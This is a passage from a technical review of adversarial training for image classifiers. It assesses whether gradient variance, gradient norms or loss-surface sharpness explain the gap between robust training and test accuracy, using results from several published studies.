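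Liu and colleagues also restarted the learning rate and budget twice during training and combined the networks from the three periods. With a constant budget, this method cut the ResNet-18's robust error to 48.98 per cent. Adding the linear budget schedule reduced it only to 48.60 per cent, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. These errors were measured after the final epoch, so they do not show whether the schedule improved the best checkpoint, reduced the later decline or narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

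The clearest benefit was at the start of training. On MNIST with a large budget of 0.4, very small convolutional networks failed to converge at a constant budget but trained successfully with either schedule. Gradually raising the learning rate worked less well at a low final rate, and at higher rates some runs failed to converge. These results support the second premise, that strong attacks can make optimisation difficult. They give little support to the third, because a network that fails to converge performs badly on both training and test images.

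## Cases where gradients and the gap do not move together

Training on random labels shows that unstable gradients are neither sufficient nor necessary for a wide robust generalisation gap.

### Random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Random labels carry no information about new images, so a network can fit them only by memorising each training image. With the true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached almost 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES again reached almost 100 per cent, but PGD-AT failed to converge.

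TRADES therefore had a gap of 99.40 points, with robust accuracy of 99.55 per cent on the training set and 0.15 per cent on the test set. The gap in the matching run with true labels was 62.18 points. The test figure is far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing because an attack can overturn a prediction that is right only by chance. PGD-AT must have had a small gap, because it never fitted the training set.

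The same difference appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures and with a Euclidean perturbation budget. The difference depended on the size of the budget, since PGD-AT could fit random labels at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. Larger networks, single-step attacks, a lower learning rate and a cosine schedule did not help PGD-AT converge at the usual budget. Neither did Adam, so the difficulty is not specific to momentum SGD.

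### Measuring the instability

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of PGD-AT to unstable gradients and support this with two tests. In the first, they moved the parameters of an untrained network in a random direction, by up to 5 per cent of the size of each filter. They generated new adversarial examples at each point and measured how far each image's gradient had moved from its starting value. With PGD-AT, the gradient changed abruptly even when the parameters moved very little, which the bound on gradient jumps allows. The gradients of TRADES and of the ordinary loss changed more gradually.

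The other test measured the cosine similarity between gradients on the same images in successive epochs (1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The similarity was lower for PGD-AT, but this could partly be a result of the failed training rather than its cause.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the gradients of PGD-AT have a large variance, but both tests measure how gradients change as the parameters move, not σ², the spread across images at fixed parameters. PGD also starts from a random point, so two attacks on an unchanged network can produce different perturbations. Unless the attacks in the first test reused the same starting points, some of the abrupt change may have come from this randomness.

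TRADES also has a built-in advantage at the start of training, because an untrained network makes nearly the same prediction for an image with and without a perturbation. The penalty on the difference between the two predictions, and its gradient, are therefore close to zero. Dong and colleagues found that the gradient of the clean loss dominated early TRADES training and that the penalty's gradient became larger later, so TRADES memorised the clean images first and their perturbed copies afterwards.

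### Phasing in the adversarial loss

To test whether this order matters, Dong and colleagues made PGD-AT follow it too. They minimised

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\gamma)\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training, which fits random labels easily, and at γ = 1 it is exactly PGD-AT. With this schedule, training on random labels converged. The network could therefore fit the perturbed images all along, but PGD-AT could not reach that solution from a random start.

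This is good evidence for the second premise, that unstable gradients can hinder optimisation, but it counts against the third. No network can predict random labels on new images much better than chance, so if the phased run fitted its training set as closely as TRADES did, its gap was around 90 points or more. Steadier optimisation created the gap by letting the network memorise the training labels.

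### Whether the result carries over to true labels

Random labels are an extreme case because a network can fit them only by memorising them, so anything that helps optimisation must widen the gap. With true labels, steadier gradients could also help a network learn patterns that hold for new images.

Some of Dong and colleagues' own results support this reply. They trained a ResNet-18 on true labels and recorded the fall in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last:

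| Dataset | PGD-AT (points) | TRADES (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.72 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.65 | 2.23 |
| SVHN | 7.54 | 2.46 |

TRADES, the method with steadier gradients, overfitted less on all three datasets, as the gradient explanation predicts. But TRADES also trains on clean images and does not train the network to predict the label on perturbed ones, so the comparison cannot show that steadier gradients reduced the overfitting. The comparison also concerns robust overfitting rather than the generalisation gap.

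Dong and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The gap grew steadily with the share of random labels until training stopped converging. To find out why PGD-AT failed at 80 per cent noise, they compared the gradient norms of 100 correctly labelled and 100 mislabelled images. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helped the network learn from them. In PGD-AT the two norms were almost identical, so the mislabelled images could outweigh the correctly labelled ones.

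PGD-AT can also fail to converge with true labels, but only at very large perturbation budgets. It failed at 64/255, eight times the usual budget, while TRADES reached about 50 per cent accuracy on the training set. This failure also prevents a wide generalisation gap.

Raising the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training seems to make little difference to robust accuracy when the final budget is the usual 8/255. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with true labels and raised the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. The best robust accuracy was 53.65, 53.27 and 53.62 per cent respectively, compared with 53.58 per cent for a constant budget. Any early instability in PGD-AT at 8/255 therefore does not appear to lower the best robust accuracy when the labels are true.

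### Larger batches

Varying the batch size tests the effect of noise more directly, because the variance of the mini-batch gradient is about σ²/B. Pang and colleagues trained two networks with batches of 64 to 512 images, using either a fixed initial learning rate of 0.1 or one scaled in proportion to the batch size. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at the best checkpoint.

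| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate | Wide ResNet, fixed rate | Wide ResNet, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31 | 52.48 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 53.58 | 53.58 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.20 | 52.52 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.69 | 53.36 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images at a fixed learning rate cuts the variance of the batch gradient to about a quarter, yet robust accuracy fell by 2.9 points for the ResNet-18 and 6.4 points for the Wide ResNet. At face value, this is the opposite of what the gradient explanation predicts.

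However, every run lasted 110 epochs, so the larger batch also reduced the number of updates from about 43,000 to 11,000. Weight decay acts once per update, so it had a quarter of its usual effect in each epoch. This may account for most of the fall. When Pang and colleagues kept the batch at 128 and lowered the Wide ResNet's weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, robust accuracy dropped to 52.08 and 49.45 per cent. Raising the batch to 256 and 512 at a fixed learning rate is roughly equivalent to lowering the weight decay to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, and it gave similar accuracies of 52.90 and 50.17 per cent.

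Scaling the learning rate with batch size restores the total weight decay, and the larger batches then came within about 1.1 points of the standard batch size. But this scaling also keeps the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, and the strength of SGD's random motion depends on that ratio. The scaled runs therefore hardly test the effect of noise, while the fixed-rate runs change several things at once. Best-checkpoint accuracy also doesn't measure the generalisation gap or the late decline.

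### Adaptive optimizers

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, so large gradients do not automatically produce large steps. If momentum SGD did badly because it handles large gradients poorly, Adam might be expected to do better. In Pang and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet-18, it did worse:

| Optimizer | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
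|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.83 | 53.78 | 48.22 |
| Adam | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 |
| AdamW | 81.68 | 46.58 | 42.39 |

Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy than momentum SGD, so it had not failed to train. The comparison may still be unfair to the adaptive optimizers, because they used a single initial learning rate of 0.0001 and a stepwise schedule that was common for SGD.

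The result is evidence against the broad claim that SGD is the wrong family of optimizers for adversarial training, but it provides little evidence about ENGM. Adam rescales the gradient after averaging over the batch, so a hard image keeps its large share of that average, whereas ENGM shortens the hard image's gradient before averaging.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues recorded a surge in per-example gradient norm when catastrophic overfitting occurred in single-step training. The norm had been almost constant until robustness collapsed in epoch 64. They suggest that the per-example gradients had previously cancelled each other out and that this balance broke when the network began to fit each image's label separately.

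Restricting training to a subspace kept the gradient norm low and prevented the collapse. Final robust accuracy was 47.88 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24.55 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with zero on both without the restriction. However, a cyclic learning rate without the restriction also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, with a final accuracy of 45.69 per cent, although it failed on CIFAR-100.

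Some images trigger the collapse more easily than others. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of their input gradients. As they increased the attack's step size, networks trained on the images with long gradients collapsed first. Giving such images smaller attack steps prevented the collapse, even though the average step (10.8/255) was larger than the standard method's (8/255). This remedy changes the perturbed images but not the optimizer.

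These results link large gradients to a loss of robustness, but not to a wide generalisation gap. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy under PGD fell to near zero on both the training and test images, so the gap measured with PGD almost vanished just as the gradient norm rose sharply.

Li and colleagues argue that the two failures have a common basis, because the gradient norm rises in both and subspace training reduces both. This evidence is suggestive, but restricting training to 80 directions could prevent each failure for a different reason.

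### Accounts of the collapse from 2026

Recent work gives several explanations of catastrophic overfitting, none of which centres on gradient size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues describe it as fitting to a fixed perturbation size. Their collapsed network, trained at 8/255, resisted single-step perturbations of 6/255 but not those of 2/255. In their experiments, the input gradients at the start of the attack and at the perturbed image began to point in different directions about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the single-step attack.

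Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They propose to repair affected networks by fine-tuning or partly reinitialising them, and to suppress abnormally large weights during training.

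Pan (2026) gives gradient noise a larger role in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks and saved a checkpoint every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. A running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates kept a PGD accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent throughout.

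Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the current values. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent along the line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level. If the loss is almost flat in some direction $v$, the expected SGD update in that direction, $-\eta\langle\nabla L,v\rangle$, is close to zero. The gradient then does little to return the weights, so noise can move them along $v$ in a random walk whose variance after $T$ updates is proportional to σ²T.

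This would give gradient variance a direct role in the collapse, but random noise cannot be the whole cause here. The measurements come from plain single-step training, which Pan acknowledges has a biased drift. The argument also claims that averaging removes the drift, but averaging only delays it, because the average of a random walk drifts too, with about a third of the variance of the walk's endpoint. In 4 of 11 runs that collapsed, the averaged network also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later.

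Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation robustness falls more than eight points below its best value. When it was combined with a modified single-step method, none of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, whereas two of the four runs without it did. The remedy does not limit the gradients, so this failure can be prevented without controlling the gradient norm.

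### Gradient norms across 1,344 networks

Many networks are needed to show whether gradients and the gap usually move together. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared many measures with the robust generalisation gap. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and the use of adversarial weight perturbation, a method meant to find flatter solutions.

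Their main statistic is Kendall's rank correlation. If network $i$ has gap $G_i$ and gradient norm $m_i$, then for $N$ networks

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{sign}(G_i-G_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(m_i-m_j).$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means that the network with the larger gradient norm has the larger gap in every pair, and −1 means that it has the smaller gap in every pair. With $\tau=-0.32$ and no ties, the network with the larger norm has the larger gap in 34 per cent of pairs.

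Kim and colleagues measured parameter and input gradients on clean and perturbed training images. The parameter-gradient measure is the average per-example norm μ, computed with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The last three columns show the average correlation among networks that share one property.

| Gradient | Training images | All networks | Same number of attack steps | Same training method | Similar adversarial training loss |
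|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Clean | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Parameters | Perturbed | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Inputs | Clean | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Inputs | Perturbed | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Across all networks, the parameter gradient on perturbed images, which is the gradient relevant to the explanation under test, has a correlation of −0.32 with the gap, so networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. How well a network fits its training set probably explains much of this. The cross-entropy loss on perturbed training images correlated with the gap at −0.78. A network that fits those images closely has short error vectors, which make its gradients small, but it also tends to have a wide gap.

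The choice of networks also lowers the correlation. The number of combinations implies that 192 of the 1,344 networks had ordinary training, which leaves large gradients on perturbed images and a robust gap near zero. Another 576 were trained on single-step attacks, and some of these may have collapsed, with the same result. Networks with this pattern provide no evidence about how well robustness generalises.

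Comparing networks with similar loss removes most of these differences. When Kim and colleagues grouped the networks into bins of width 0.1 by their loss on perturbed training images, the correlation changed from −0.32 to 0.13. The gradient explanation predicts a positive correlation, but this one is weak. The network with the larger norm also has the larger gap in about 56 per cent of pairs, and the correlation's standard deviation across bins is 0.16, which is larger than the correlation.

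The sign of the correlation also depends on the training setup. For parameter gradients on clean images, the correlation was 0.50 when only the number of attack steps differed between networks, but −0.17 among networks with the same number of steps. Collapsed single-step networks may explain this reversal, since they can fit clean images closely, which makes their gradients small, but have no robustness and therefore no gap. When only the batch size differed, the correlation for parameter gradients on perturbed images was −0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the gradient norm had no consistent relationship with the gap.

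The norm of the input gradient on clean images predicted the gap more reliably. It correlated negatively with the gap in every comparison in the table, so networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues found that this measure also predicted the gap in more than 100 publicly released networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This does not test the gradient explanation, which concerns parameter gradients. Across Kim's networks, the input-gradient and parameter-gradient norms on clean images have quite different relationships with the gap.

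### Gradient variance in ordinary training

Kim and colleagues measured gradient norms but not variance. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues had earlier measured variance in ordinary training, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), first after one epoch and again when the cross-entropy loss had fallen to about 0.01. The later measurement predicted generalisation better in a comparison that accounted for the dropout rate. Jiang and colleagues consider a link between lower variance and better generalisation plausible, because techniques such as batch normalisation make training stable at higher learning rates, which implies less noise in the mini-batch gradient.

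Measuring every network at the same loss avoids much of the problem in Kim's overall correlations. Matching the loss is harder in adversarial training because PGD-AT and TRADES minimise different losses. It also doesn't separate variance from norm, because the two measure nearly the same thing at such a low loss. Jiang and colleagues add that variance late in training reflects a kind of flatness, so it may predict generalisation for that reason.

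Researchers still use these measures outside adversarial training. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes mini-batch gradient variance among its candidate predictors, measured during training and at the final solution. Its gradient norm is the norm of the mini-batch average, not μ. A comparable test for adversarial training would take networks with the same adversarial training loss, measure σ² on perturbed images, and compare it with their robust gaps.

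## Sharpness and its relation to the gradients

Jiang and colleagues remark that late gradient variance reflects a kind of flatness, which connects it to sharpness, the best-known alternative to the gradient explanation. A solution is sharp if the loss rises quickly when the parameters move a little, and flat if it rises slowly. Sharpness could widen the gap because the test loss always differs slightly from the training loss as a function of the parameters. Suppose that near the solution the training loss is $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$ and the test loss is the same curve shifted by $s$. At the training minimum, $\theta=0$, the gap is $\frac12\lambda s^2$, which is proportional to the curvature $\lambda$.

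### Three measures and the problem of scale

Let $\hat R(\theta)$ be the average adversarial loss on the training set and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace of $H$ adds up the curvature in all directions, so one direction of curvature 100 counts the same as a hundred directions of curvature 1. A more direct measure moves the weights by some distance $\rho$ and records how much the loss rises, either on average over random directions or in the worst direction. At a smooth minimum of a network with $p$ parameters, and for small $\rho$, these are

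$$\text{worst increase}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max},\qquad \text{average increase}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{p}.$$

All of these measures can change when the network's function does not. Take the two-weight network with output $abx$, one example with $x=1$ and target 1, and the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Any weights with $ab=1$ fit the example perfectly, and there both the largest eigenvalue and the trace equal $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for $a=b=1$ and about 100 for $a=10$, $b=0.1$. Rescaling changed the gradient variance by about the same factor of fifty. The loss increase at a fixed distance $\rho$ also depends on the scaling, but this dependence disappears if the distance is relative to the weights in each layer. For example, raising both weights by 10 per cent takes $ab$ from 1 to 1.21 in either network, and the loss from 0 to 0.022.

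*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) demonstrated the problem on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Doubling the weights cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected robustness. Both ratios are close to the factor of four that theory predicts when normalisation cancels the change of scale.

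In adversarial training, researchers usually compute the Hessian with the perturbed images held fixed, because differentiating through the attack takes too much computation. A Hessian computed this way leaves out jumps in the gradient. In the earlier one-parameter example with $\epsilon=1.2$, the loss has a kink at its minimum, $\theta=0$. Moving $\theta$ to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.011, but curvature accounts for only 0.00006 of that. Measures that rerun the attack after moving the weights, such as Stutz and colleagues', include the effect of the kink.

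### How the gradients enter

A model with one parameter separates sharpness from gradient variance. Let the loss on example $i$ be $\frac12\lambda(\theta-a_i)^2$, so that each example pulls $\theta$ towards its own value $a_i$. Its gradient is $\lambda(\theta-a_i)$. The average gradient is zero at the mean of the $a_i$, where

$$\sigma^2=\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a),\qquad \text{sharpness}=\lambda,\qquad \text{loss}=\frac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(a).$$

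| λ | Var(a) | Gradient variance σ² | Sharpness | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The top two rows have equal variance but different sharpness, and the bottom two have equal sharpness but different variance. Variance depends on both curvature and disagreement between examples. In this model it equals twice the sharpness times the training loss, so the two measures rank solutions with the same training loss identically. A solution that fits the training data better than another can have lower variance and still be sharper.

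Training methods that look for flat solutions minimise the worst loss within some distance $\rho$ instead of the loss itself. For a short step $\nu$, the loss changes by about $\langle\bar g,\nu\rangle$. This is largest when $\nu$ points along the average gradient $\bar g$ and has length $\rho$, so

$$\max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}\hat R(\theta+\nu)\approx\hat R(\theta)+\max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}\langle\bar g,\nu\rangle=\hat R(\theta)+\rho\,\|\bar g\|.$$

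To first order, looking for flat solutions means penalising the norm of the mean gradient, not the average per-example norm μ. At a minimum of the training loss, this penalty is zero however large the individual gradients are, and the leading term is the curvature term $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$.

In practice the two are closer, because training computes the weight perturbation from one mini-batch at a time, so the penalty is $\rho$ times the average norm of the mini-batch gradient. On Dabouei and colleagues' figures for a budget of 8/255, this norm at a minimum of the loss would be at most about 1.2 for batches of 128 and about 10 (μ itself) for a batch of one image. The method therefore penalises per-example gradients strongly when batches are tiny and hardly at all when they are large.

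Jumps also add to the worst loss. Integrating Liu and colleagues' inequality for the gradient along the step from $\theta$ to $\theta+\nu$ gives

$$\hat R(\theta+\nu)-\hat R(\theta)\le\rho\,\|\bar g\|+\frac{C_\theta\rho^2}{2}+2\epsilon C_x\,\rho.$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, whereas the curvature term shrinks in proportion to $\rho^2$. For small weight perturbations, a solution can therefore be sharp mainly because the worst-case inputs switch, even if the loss has little curvature between these switches.

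### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2020. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad \|\nu^{(l)}\|\le\xi\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|\ \text{for each layer } l.$$

At each update, the algorithm perturbs the images, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. It limits the move in proportion to the size of each layer's weights, which avoids the problem of scale.

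Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots of the loss, whereas Stutz and colleagues measured it for AWP and many other variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 150 epochs with an image perturbation budget of 8/255. Their average-case measure is the rise in robust loss after adding random perturbations with half the norm of the weights to every layer. Their worst-case measure uses a perturbation with only 0.075 per cent of the weights' norm, chosen jointly with the image perturbations to maximise the loss.

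The table lists nine of the variants in order of robust training error. Label smoothing replaces the 0-or-1 labels with less extreme ones, and self-supervision adds a task that needs no labels. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find flat regions, and AutoAugment is a strong form of data augmentation.

| Variant | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) | Average-case loss increase | Test error with early stopping (%) |
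|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 0.65 | 54.0 |
| Weight averaging | 10.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 53.0 |
| PGD-AT | 10.7 | 62.8 | 52.1 | 1.21 | 54.6 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 9/255 | 11.1 | 60.9 | 49.8 | 1.33 | 53.8 |
| AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 53.6 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 48.9 |
| Self-supervision | 45.0 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 0.33 | 56.8 |
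| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 12.5 | 0.28 | 56.9 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 54.0 | 6.1 | 0.49 | 53.5 |

AWP made the solution flatter on both measures (the worst-case figure fell from 6.48 to 2.68) and narrowed the gap from 52.1 to 11.2 points. Of that 40.9-point reduction, 32.4 points came from higher error on the training images and only 8.5 from lower error on the test images. Early stopping accounts for most of the 8.5 points, since AWP was only one point ahead of PGD-AT at the best checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each error rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and a one-point difference is weak evidence.

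### How well flatness predicts the gap

Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found that the robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case loss increase and 0.54 with the worst-case increase. The weaker worst-case correlation fits poorly with AWP's rationale, which rests on worst-case directions, although Stutz and colleagues note that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen perturbation size. Flatness also tracked robust overfitting during training. Both loss increases grew once the test loss began to rise after the first learning-rate cut, and early stopping selected a flatter point in the same training run.

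These correlations have the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' correlations for gradient norms, because fitting the training images closely increases both sharpness and the gap in robust error. Across the 19 variants in Stutz and colleagues' full table, the average-case increase has a correlation of 0.86 with that gap and −0.86 with robust training error.

Comparing variants with similar training error removes much of this effect, and the relationship then disappears. Among the four variants with training errors of 8 to 11 per cent, the gap gets smaller as the solution gets sharper. Among the five with errors of 43 to 48 per cent, Entropy-SGD has the flattest solution and the widest gap, while AutoAugment has the sharpest solution and nearly the narrowest gap. Nine networks are too few to establish a reverse relationship, and the differences within each group are small. But these results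 provide no evidence that flatness narrows the gap in error beyond what its association with higher training error would explain.

A network's confidence also affects these measurements. Doubling all of its logits leaves the predicted classes unchanged, but it roughly doubles the loss on badly misclassified images and magnifies the rise in loss when the weights move. Any correlation between two quantities that both grow with confidence is therefore partly due to confidence itself. Label smoothing, for example, halved the loss increase relative to PGD-AT, but the gap in error was a point wider.

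Random labels provide a harder test. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues compared four measures on networks trained with true or random labels:

- the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input), divided by the margin of the predictions
- the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the same margin
- the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image
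- the flatness of the adversarial loss when the weights move in a random direction

On the first three measures, networks trained on random labels could score as simpler than networks trained on true labels, even though the random-label networks had far wider generalisation gaps. Weight flatness was the most reliable of the four. Dong and colleagues still concluded that existing measures do not adequately explain robust generalisation, and they did not report a correlation for any of them.

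### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine the size of the weights and the curvature in one number:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\|W_k\|_F\,\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,H_k},$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$, $\|W_k\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $H_k$ is the Hessian with respect to those weights.

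The index comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of generalisation bound for networks with random noise in their weights. Let the noise in layer $k$ have variance $s_k^2$. The layer adds two terms to the bound. The first is $\|W_k\|_F^2/(2cs_k^2)$, where $c$ is a positive constant, and it grows as the noise gets smaller. The second is the increase in training loss caused by the noise, which is at most about $s_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_k$. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it is then $\sqrt{2/c}\;\|W_k\|_F\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,H_k}$. A flat solution has a smaller bound because more noise can be added to its weights before the training loss rises much.

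The index does not change under the rescaling that makes the plain trace unreliable. In the two-weight network with $ab=1$, each layer contributes $|a||b|$, so the total is 2 for every choice of $a$ and $b$. The derivation assumes, among other things, Gaussian noise and a negligible average gradient. It also leaves out a term that compares the test loss with and without noise. This is harmless if noise raises the test loss, as one would normally expect near a good solution.

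Xu and Zhang tracked the index while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index fluctuated widely but followed the robust gap, and both rose during robust overfitting. The size of the weights mattered most early in training, and the trace mattered most after the learning-rate cut. Similar curves within a single run are modest support, since any quantity that rises late in training, including gradient variance, would match.

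Xu and Zhang then used the index to set the learning rate. After epoch 100, the algorithm adjusted the rate according to the index's value whenever that value exceeded a threshold. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.82 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 6.69 points under the standard schedule, and the best checkpoint improved from 53.04 to 53.80 per cent. This is stronger evidence for the schedule than for the index as an explanation of why networks overfit, because the index affects the network only through the learning rate, and any rule that produced the same sequence of rates would produce the same network. They also found that thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well.

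### Does adversarial training lead to sharper solutions?

Sharpness can explain why the gap is wider in adversarial training than in ordinary training only if adversarial training ends in sharper regions of the loss surface. Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether it does.

Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues grew consistently with the perturbation budget, even when divided by the typical size of the loss at random parameters. This rules out a simple difference in the scale of the loss as the explanation.

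Feng and Paudice instead followed the largest eigenvalue throughout training. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the iterates diverge if λ exceeds $2/\eta$. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about this limit and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice found that in adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated and drifted down to well below $2/\eta$.

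This happened in four types of network, with both single-step and PGD attacks, and on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. When Feng and Paudice replaced the adversarial perturbations with small random ones, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a loss function that changes from step to step does not by itself cause the decline.

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
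|---|---|---|
| Training images | All of CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images in four classes |
| Optimizer | Momentum SGD with mini-batches | Full-batch gradient descent |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold twice | Constant |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Attack in the main runs | Ten-step PGD | Single-step |
| Comparison | Between budgets, for trained networks | Over time, with and without an attack |

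The choice of loss probably explains much of the conflict. With cross-entropy and two classes, the main part of the Hessian weights each image's contribution by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and 0.21 at $p=0.7$. Ordinary training makes a network confident about nearly every training image, so the curvature shrinks. An attack keeps the predictions less certain and the curvature higher. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression on data that remain separable under attack. For fixed weights, the Hessian's eigenvalues grow with the attack budget because the attack moves images closer to the decision boundary. If the attack lowers an image's score from 3 to 1, the factor rises from 0.045 to 0.197.

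Squared error has no such factor, so the curvature remains even when the fit is perfect. Feng and Paudice chose this loss because it shows the edge of stability most clearly in ordinary training. The curvature of their ordinarily trained networks therefore stays near a high limit, while Liu and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks have low curvature because their predictions are confident. Adversarially trained networks can look sharp compared with Liu and colleagues' networks and flat compared with Feng and Paudice's.

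Ignoring momentum, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the stability limit on sharpness from 20 to 200, so the network can settle in regions that were previously too sharp. This is consistent with the increase in sharpness that accompanies robust overfitting after a cut. Feng and Paudice kept the learning rate constant, so their runs do not include this stage.

They support their result with a small model in which the decline can be proved. The model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its loss depends on how far the product $(x+\delta)y$ is from a target of zero. The attacker chooses $\delta$ between $-c$ and $c$. Without an attacker, any point with $xy=0$ is a minimum, and gradient descent from a suitable start ends at a point with sharpness just under $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With an attacker, any non-zero $y$ leaves some loss, so training shrinks $y$ to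 zero. The final sharpness is then of order $\eta+c^2$, which is tiny when the learning rate and the attacker's budget $c$ are small. Setting $y$ to zero makes the model ignore its input, which is the best response to the attacker here. An image classifier cannot ignore its input and still be accurate, so the mechanism may not carry over.

Liu and colleagues' setting is much closer to the one in which large gaps occur, so their result deserves more weight for practical training. However, they use raw eigenvalues, which depend on the scale of the weights, and Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across their networks. Feng and Paudice's result shows that attacking the training images does not always produce sharper solutions. Repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison with squared error, and with a sharpness measure relative to the size of the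 weights, would show how much of the trend is due to confidence alone.

### Where flatness fails to protect

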